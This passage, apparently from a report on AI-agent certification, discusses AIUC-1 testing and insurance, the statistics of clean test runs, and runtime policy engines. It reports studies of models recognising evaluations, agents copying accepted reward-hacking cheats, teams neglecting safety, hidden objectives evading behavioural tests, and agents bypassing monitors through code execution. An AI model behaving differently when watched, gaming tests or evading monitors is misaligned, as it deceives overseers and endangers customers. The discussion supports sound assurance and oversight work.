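ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Schellman audited UiPath, which makes office automation software, and UiPath announced tests on "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" (quoted in ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*). KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of its agentic platform, aIQ Capture. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, an accounting software company, announced its certificate in November.

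These totals show only how much testing was done. ElevenLabs describes its tests as confirming that its agents are robust, but does not publish how many they failed, how serious the failures were, or how many it fixed before receiving the certificate. The figures should exist, because Limebear says the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. If the agents had failed 1% of the tests, that would be about 58 failures, which could be anything from clumsy answers to leaks of customers' data. Even a perfect score would show only that the agents handled the situations chosen for testing.

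Which agents the tests covered also matters. Customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on ElevenLabs' platform, for purposes as different as sales and scheduling. A customer can seek its own certificate, and ElevenLabs estimates that the platform's built-in safeguards already meet up to 75% of the requirements. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, took four weeks to get a certificate for an agent that answers enquiries about homes, and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests.

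A shop that builds its refund agent on this platform should not treat ElevenLabs' certificate as its own. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate cannot by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. The remaining 25% of the requirements may include the ones most important for refunds, such as limits on how much the agent can pay out. A bank dealing with the shop could ask for the shop's own report and, as Zeltser suggests, the latest quarterly test results.

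### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders want to combine standards, audits and insurance into what they call "AI confidence infrastructure", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. They have an opening because many established insurers are backing away from AI, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes. ElevenLabs took out the first policy based on AIUC-1. It covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent making things up, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

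TBPN Digest also reports that traditional insurers back the policy. ElevenLabs' announcement does not name the insurers, give the policy's limits and exclusions, or disclose how much of a loss AIUC would bear itself. The main argument for linking insurance to certification depends on these details.

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to look for the agent's faults before covering it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument about the most advanced AI. It objects to letting developers choose and pay private certifiers, and would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. AIUC-1 has features of both arrangements, since the developer pays for a certificate and an insurer then relies on it.

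The incentive weakens as the certifier's share of the losses shrinks. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring insurance premiums, that AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying an agent that has a 5% chance of causing an insured loss of $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so AIUC would lose money on average if it bore all of it. If AIUC bears a tenth and other insurers bear the rest, its expected loss is only $10,000, and it still gains on average by issuing the certificate.

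AIUC can probably cover only a small share of large losses. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million, and repeats its premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. AIUC could not pay for damage that large from its own funds. The insurers behind it would then have the strongest interest in honest tests, so it would help to let them see the raw results and commission their own tests.

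Even an insurer that bore every loss would not need to publish its test results. It needs accurate tests to set a price, but it can charge a higher premium for a risky agent without telling anyone else about the risk. It also has little reason to look for harms that never lead to claims. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer £15, the customer is unlikely to sue, so thousands of such refusals could cost the insurer nothing.

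### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and has an insurance business. Zeltser calls the resulting incentives the most consequential question about the scheme, and cites Zack Korman's argument that they create a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers the nearest precedent to be credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

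AIUC's help with repairs adds another conflict. If its team has advised the shop on how to stop unauthorised refunds, a failed test may reflect badly on that advice. The team might also prepare the shop for the tests it knows are coming. Separating the advisers from the testers would reduce the conflict, even if both groups stayed within AIUC. TÜV NORD's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* similarly requires that whoever decides to suspend a certificate did not carry out the audit.

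Outside firms, including Schellman, the standards organisation BSI and the accounting firm Sensiba, do part of the work. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits companies' policies and operational controls. Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation in November. An auditor that finds false records can stop AIUC from relying on them. But the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC also decides who may be an auditor, so auditors may hesitate to criticise its tests.

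Zeltser reports the founders' main reply, that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This is a serious answer, and AIUC could make it much stronger by publishing its share of the losses. AIUC also acknowledged its commercial interest to the FSB, and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". That could happen with AIUC's own tests. If they missed a weakness in a popular model, every certified agent that used the model might share it, and the insurers could face many claims at once.

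Some certified companies have also helped write the standard. ElevenLabs, for example, is a "Technical Contributor" that advises on requirements for voice agents. It knows more than most about how such agents fail, and the standard would probably be worse without that knowledge. But it also has an interest in requirements that its own products already meet, especially since it sells its platform as a quick route to certification. AIUC publishes a record of changes to the standard. The record would be more useful if it also identified who proposed each change and which certified companies supported it.

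### The accountants' partnership

On 19 October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering what the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has much more experience of supervising auditors than AIUC does. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

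SOC 2 is the AICPA's framework for reports on the controls that a service company uses to protect data. An accountant examines evidence of those controls, either on one date or over a period, and gives an opinion. For the refund agent, the SOC 2 part might cover who at the software company can open customers' records, while the AIUC-1 part would cover whether a customer can trick the agent into revealing them. A buyer needs to know both, because securing the database does little good if the agent discloses its contents to strangers.

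The AICPA's involvement could make the audit more credible because accountants have professional duties that a start-up's own assessors may lack. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points to the licensing system that enforces their objectivity and independence. But Zeltser notes that auditors have threatened SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" reports. Better supervision of auditors also wouldn't remove the central conflict of interest if AIUC continues to run the technical tests, issue the certificates and profit from the insurance.

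The combined review does not guarantee that an agent is safe, either. In its submission, AIUC distinguishes certification, which shows conformity with set criteria, from assurance about a particular deployment, which examines whether the controls for a defined use are well designed and working. AIUC adds that neither guarantees safety or relieves a bank of responsibility. A buyer should therefore ask whether the new reports cover the agent as the buyer will use it or only as the vendor sells it.

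### Schemes that certify the organisation, or nobody

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, which resembles the safety management system a carmaker needs. An auditor might check that the online shop reviews its refund agent's mistakes and assigns someone to correct them, but would not normally try to trick the agent into paying. According to Limebear, a certificate lasts three years with annual surveillance audits, which would be too slow for an agent.

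ISO/IEC 42001 separates powers more clearly. National accreditation bodies examine the certifiers, so the standard's author does not choose them. India's board, NABCB, for example, checks that each certifier takes responsibility for its own decisions to grant, refuse, renew or suspend a certificate, according to its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). KPMG and Schellman's other clients can hold both certificates. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both, because AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around it.

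The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop AIUC-1, also runs STAR for AI, a programme in which organisations publish assessments of their AI controls. These assessments use the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures. Auditors mostly examine records and procedures. For example, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tell them to inspect contracts, testing records and the handling of legal violations. Public assessments help buyers compare companies, but they do not replace attacking the refund agent to see what it does.

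Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance and comes with no certificate. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable for it, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. A small shop could use this advice to set up its refund agent at little cost. But a bank would have only the shop's word that it had followed the advice, whereas with AIUC-1 the bank could at least ask for a test report.

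## What tests before deployment can show about an agent

If the shop gives its bank a test report on the refund agent, the bank still has to decide how much the tests prove. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* that a business agent should earn a "trust certificate" in simulated work before a company's systems let it run. Their proposal sets out every step from the agent's permissions to the final verdict, so it is a useful example of what tests can do and where they fall short.

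### Trust certificates for business agents

The certificate applies to an operating envelope with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations it must follow, and its level of autonomy. The least autonomous agents suggest actions to a person, and the most autonomous act alone and report afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal's example is an agent that looks for money laundering at an American financial company. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file official reports and pass a case to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. One of its safety properties is that it never tells customers it has reported them.

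The test cases come from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and business measures. A program goes through the ontology item by item. For each regulation, it writes at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where the agent should spot a violation. If the regulation sets a threshold, such as $10,000 for reporting a transaction, the program adds cases just above and just below it. It also writes cases that test business calculations, and attacks meant to make the agent ignore its instructions or exceed its authority.

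An AI model judges each response, and the agent is approved if at least 95% pass and rejected if fewer than 80% do. In between, a person with the right authority must review the agent before it can run. A cryptographic signature ties the certificate to the exact code, model version and ontology version, so changing any of these cancels the certificate. This rule is much stricter than AIUC-1's examples of important changes.

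The envelope requires safety properties to hold every time, but an agent can fail one case in 20 and still be approved. A refund agent that failed 40 cases out of 1,000 would pass whether it had made 40 small arithmetic errors or 40 payments to fraudsters. A certifier should set a separate limit for each property and reject an agent for any breach of the most serious properties.

Tuan and Sanyal compared ways of writing test cases, but did not test whether certified agents turn out to be safe. They gave a language model four different amounts of information and asked it to write cases for five settings: American financial technology, insurance and healthcare, and Vietnamese banking and insurance. For each amount of information, the model wrote three sets of 30 cases per setting, or 1,800 cases in all. An AI judge then compared the cases with a checklist of 125 legal requirements and with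 25 faults that the researchers had planted in agents.

| Information given to the model | Legal requirements covered | Faults the cases should reveal | Faults revealed when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| The same, plus invented users and types of case | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

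The structured ontology covered the most requirements, but only its lead over the invented users was statistically reliable. That lead also appeared when two other models wrote the test cases. When the test cases were run, those from the ontology revealed the fewest faults, although with only 25 faults this could be chance.

Under the proposal, tests must cover at least 95% of the legal requirements, but even the best method missed more than half of them. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate either. Tuan and Sanyal describe their pass marks as illustrative, since nobody has compared them with how often approved agents cause incidents. They also disclose that Tuan founded the company whose platform they evaluated, and that one author designed both the ontology and the checklist. In the main experiment, the same AI model wrote the cases and judged them.

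A reported trial at a Vietnamese bank is a better argument for testing. An agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list. The tests then exposed a faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Tests are good at finding faults like this, which recur under the same conditions. It is much harder to prove with tests that few faults remain.

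### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its interactions, and a certifier gives it n tests that are independent of one another and representative of its real work. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a large p. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

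(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This rule of thumb gave the limit of 1.2% for 250 prescription renewals in Utah. If ElevenLabs' agents had passed all 5,835 of their AIUC-1 tests, and if those tests met both conditions, the limit would be about 1 in 1,950, or some 510 failures in a million interactions. A single failed test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 1,230.

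A bank that wanted to rule out more than one wrong payment in 100,000 would need 300,000 tests without a failure. But an agent with exactly that error rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. To have a 95% chance, an agent would have to make only about one wrong payment in 5.8 million. A certifier that allows no failures will therefore reject many agents that are good enough. It can avoid this by running more tests and allowing a few failures.

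Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the classic calculation of this kind for driverless cars in *Driving to safety*, and Smith (2018) quotes their example in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the death rate). This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock found that some other demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot show the cars are safe.

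Their calculation ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list by a researcher who has reworked the problem, objects that nobody would build such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence, although strong claims remain hard to prove.

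The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. Suppose the shop is 90% sure that the agent fails once in 100,000 interactions, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it fail once in 1,000. After 5,835 clean tests, the shop can be more than 99.9% sure that the fault is absent. If the suspected fault instead caused one failure in 20,000 interactions, the same tests would raise the shop's confidence only from 90% to 92%, because a fault that rare would probably not show up in 5,835 tests.

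An agent can be tested faster than a car because many copies of it can take tests at once. A shop could run 300,000 simulated conversations in far less than 12 years, but it would struggle to make them different enough. If they were all rewordings of 500 basic stories, and rewording rarely affected whether the agent failed, the true sample size would be closer to 500 and the limit closer to 0.6%. A certificate that states the number of tests should also state how many distinct situations they covered.

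### Attacks are not a random sample

Many tests of agents before deployment are attacks, which testers choose because they might cause a failure. The share of attacks that succeed is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent will fail in use. If 2% of attacks on the refund agent succeed, the rate of wrong payments among ordinary customers may be far lower, because most customers are honest.

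The risk from a determined fraudster may be far higher than 2%, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong payment. Real attempts are not independent, since a fraudster learns from each reply. Once a wording works, the fraudster can reuse it on every copy of the agent, or sell it to others, until the shop notices.

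The 3/n rule therefore does not apply to attacks. If 5,000 attacks fail, a certifier learns that those attacks do not work on that version, and perhaps that an attacker would need some skill or patience to find one that does. The bank should still ask for these results, separately from the error rate on a random sample of the shop's past claims. The certifier could report that three experienced testers spent 40 hours each without obtaining an unauthorised refund. This is more informative than a count of attempts, which a tester can inflate with a program that rewords the same trick.

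### A high average can hide unreliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

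The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

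A refund agent that decides 97% of claims correctly could be failing in either of two ways, and each needs a different fix. It might have a 3% chance of getting any claim wrong, in which case a second check on each decision would catch many of the errors. Or it might handle most claims perfectly but always refuse customers who paid with a gift card, however often they asked, in which case the shop should send gift-card claims to its staff. Repeating the same tests would reveal the random errors, but the shop would discover the gift-card problem only if a test included a gift card.

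Models can also perform very differently on close variants of a question. In one family of four questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed answers out of 108, while the other three had 11 failed answers in total. A certifier that tested only one of the other three would have found little wrong. Because so many models failed the same variant, a second model might not have caught the mistake either.

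Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its percentages overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time. The models worked without tools and answered in a single turn, whereas an agent must often get a series of steps right.

Two of the results matter for certificates. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which should concern any shop whose agent judges photographs of damaged goods. Reliability also depended on how much reasoning a model did before answering. When the researchers turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A shop might lower this setting to save money while leaving the model, tools and instructions unchanged. A certificate should therefore record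 the setting, and changing it should trigger recertification.

### Agents that recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. That may be false if the agent can tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

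This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It is less clear whether they then behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal sense of being tested. This changed how safely some models behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied. Another study in the review added or removed a model's remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model could therefore recognise nearly every test without changing its behaviour, but a certifier cannot assume that its behaviour stays the same.

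A certifier also cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They found an internal signal in every model that distinguished tests from real conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the signal barely predicted which questions would prompt a remark about being tested.

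Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model often mentioned that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. This was the right decision. Certifiers need the same option, but Tuan and Sanyal's scheme has no verdict for inconclusive tests.

Tests can overstate or understate how well an agent will behave once deployed. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. More tests of the same kind do not correct this error, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves under test. The shop could make its tests harder to recognise by replaying past claims in its real systems while holding back the payments. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report how easily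 models can recognise each test, which would help a bank decide how far to trust the results.

### Agents that behave differently in a group

Even if each agent's test results are accurate, they may not hold once the agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and agents that could not finish had to stop and explain why.

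Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

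The model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Memory also affected how often agents cheated. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Using a fresh agent removed most of the effect, which is another reason for the shop to wipe its agent's memory between customers.

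These were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates don't predict how refund agents would behave. But the experiments suggest that if refund agents can read a log of one another's decisions, a certifier should put some improper refunds in the log, marked as paid, and see whether the agents copy them.

A team can also do worse than a single agent when no agent cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the 95% target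 meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. One task was to build a program that detects sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A certifier could not have predicted the team's results from the single agent's, or from the team's results on another task.

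The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they discovered this. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

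Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with authority to change anyone's code. All five models were Claude models, one of them also identified the behaviours from transcripts, and the goals conflicted by design, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But such a team could still build a program that misses patients even if every programmer in it deserved a certificate for writing sound code.

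### Combining guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method engineers use to draw conclusions about a system from tests of its parts. Suppose one agent summarises each customer's claim and another decides whether to pay it. The first agent guarantees an accurate summary, assuming the message comes from a customer with a real order, which the shop's login system ensures. The second guarantees that it pays only valid claims, assuming the summary is accurate. Each guarantee satisfies the next assumption, so the pair will pay only valid claims, and nobody has to test every combination of messages and decisions.

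This method assumes that an agent always produces the same output from the same message, but Tuan and Sanyal point out that language-model agents may not. A certifier can use probabilities instead. If 99% of summaries are accurate, and the second agent decides correctly on 99% of the accurate ones, the pair will get about 98% of claims right. In a chain of 20 such agents, that falls to about 82%.

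This calculation assumes that each agent is as reliable in the group as it was in its own tests. In Vaid's experiments, the rate of cheating rose from 4% to 94% when agents could see a cheat that had been accepted. A certifier could add the assumption that no agent ever sees an accepted cheat, but only after learning that this matters, and would then have to find a way to enforce it. The sepsis teams had a different problem. Each programmer was responsible for one part, and nobody had guaranteed the overall result.

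Tuan and Sanyal suggest restricting a group to the actions that every member's envelope allows. This would stop most teams from working. For example, an agent that may only read orders and an agent that may only make payments have no permitted action in common. They also suggest checking the messages between agents, which is more practical. The payment system could refuse any refund that lacks an order number or a separate approval, whatever the agents had said to one another. A certifier should also test the whole group and give it its own certificate, which names whoever is responsible for the final result and lapses when an agent joins or leaves.

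### Claims about what a model lacks

Some claims may be impossible to establish by watching what a model does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within set limits. They object to using such tests to prove that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides such an objective whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model without one.

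If a model revealed its hidden objective in one test out of 1,000, and the testers recognised it, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out a model that occasionally reveals its objective, but they can't detect one that never does. Passing these tests will become less reassuring as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each one, they compared the model access needed to verify its claims with the access outside evaluators usually get, and concluded that none could have all of its claims independently verified. This part of the paper is less convincing because they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that many of the rules may deliberately ask for a documented process instead of proof. A law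 can require a developer to describe how it assessed a danger without requiring proof that the danger is absent.

Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model, starting with a voluntary trial. The developer would make a claim that an outsider can check, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to detect when a request triggers the refusal. Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input to find which parts of the model the refusal depends on. Comparing the model before and after safety training shows whether the refusal mechanism appeared during that training.

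An outside verifier would then repeat the analysis inside a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret. An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand. The verifier would have a fixed computing budget and would publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think much of this is possible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

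In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe this accurate would still be hard to use if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The proposed trial also leaves out the hardest claims, covering only those that a verifier can test directly, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. If it succeeded, it would show that outsiders can reproduce evidence from inside a model, but not that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence may be as fragile as behavioural evidence, because a probe can give consistent results without identifying what drives the behaviour. They reply that agreement among three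 methods is more convincing than any one of them. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims.

For most business agents, the best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that a certificate does not need to rule out hidden objectives. AI control limits the harm an agent can do even if its objectives are bad. They answer that this limits the risk of a particular deployment but leaves open whether the model has hidden objectives. That is true, but the shop's bank mainly needs to know about the deployment. If the payment system sends refunds only to the card that paid, never exceeds the price of the order, and stops at a daily total, even a refund agent with a hidden objective can cost the shop only a limited amount, and an auditor can check all three limits.

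Control is less reassuring for an agent that can browse the web and run its own programs. In that agent's certificate, the auditor should list the tests they ran and the results, and should not claim that the agent is free of hidden objectives.

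## Checking an agent's actions while it runs

Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's actions while it operates, and sometimes blocking them. A certifier can use it to keep an agent inside its operating envelope and to find out whether the claims on the certificate are still true. Some failures appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that tests before deployment had not covered. The company paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before it restored limited access.

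### Why a rule needs the whole sequence

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that the violations organisations worry about are usually properties of a sequence of actions, which they call a path. A path records each step the agent has taken, including model calls, tool uses and tasks passed to other agents, with the inputs and outputs of each.

Older safeguards do not check the sequence of actions an agent takes. Instructions in the agent's prompt make bad sequences less likely but cannot prevent them. Access control can block an action, but it does not take into account what the agent did before. Only a rule that added up earlier transfers would have caught the split payment in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

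In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, each rule is a function that the monitoring software evaluates before every action:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is its path so far, and s* is the action the agent proposes to take next. Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. A bank might need Σ to keep its advisers' confidential deals from its traders, because an adviser's agent could leak a deal to a trader's agent even if each followed its own rules.

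The rule returns the probability that the action would break it, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1. It must always return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can take the log, run the rule again and confirm that the software made the right decision. This check would be impossible if another language model had made the decision without a fixed rule.

The software that does this is called a policy engine. It combines the results of all the rules into one score:

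v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

If the score is low, the action goes ahead. If it is high, the engine blocks the action, ends the task and reports the incident. In between, the engine pauses the agent and either gives it a hint about how to comply or asks a person to decide. Each organisation chooses its own thresholds.

The formula is exact only if the rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. If all ten are reacting to the same minor concern, 0.65 is far too high. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that rules can interact this way. They also say nobody yet has enough data to check the scores against real violations, so for now a score of 0.7 means "fairly serious" more than "70% likely". Two of them work at Kyvvu, a company that makes a policy engine, and their paper contains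 no experiments.

### A customer's file and an email

Suppose the online shop's refund agent may read customers' files and send email, but the shop doesn't want it to send a customer's details to outsiders. One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules covers this by giving every source of data a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send anything outside the organisation, the rule divides the highest level the agent has read so far by the maximum level.

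This example uses invented figures. A customer's file is level 9 out of 10. The engine refers an action to a person at a score of 0.3 and blocks it at 0.8.

| Proposed action | Highest level read so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier about delivery times | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Read a customer's file | 0 | 0 | Allow, and record level 9 |
| Email the same supplier again | 9 | 0.9 | Block |

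The first and third actions are identical, and access control would have allowed both. The engine does not need to reread the whole path each time, because this rule depends only on the highest level so far.

But the rule is too crude for a real refund desk, where the agent has to read a customer's file and then email that customer about the refund. The shop could exempt messages to the address in the file, but an agent that has read two customers' files could still send one customer's details to the other. Starting a new path and wiping the agent's memory for each customer would prevent that. The second email to the supplier may also have been a harmless question about deliveries. A lower sensitivity level would refer the email to a person instead of blocking it, but this would give staff more work.

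The rule also works only if every email passes through the engine. *guardscope* (2026), a study of where such controls sit, notes that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed. An agent that can write and run programs might use one to send email without the email tool. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their framework cannot rule this out, and recommend that organisations restrict code execution in high-risk uses or confine it to a closed environment.

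### What enforcement systems have achieved

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules of this kind and measures how well the rules work. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, make it take a predefined action, or tell its model to reconsider.

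In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They wrote one rule per category. The agent tried to run 422 programs. In two categories, the programs lacked the fault the instructions asked for and correctly weren't flagged. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Since every instruction was meant to be risky, the experiment doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

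A second experiment, with an agent that controlled a household robot, also included safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. This dropped to zero in all ten categories when rules were added, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a coding agent that takes 25 seconds to finish a task. If a rule calls for asking a person, though, the agent has to wait for the answer.

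These results show that rules can stop hazards that somebody has already described. Writing the rules is harder when the hazards are vague. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write rules, and these caught 87% of risky programs. However, one rule meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

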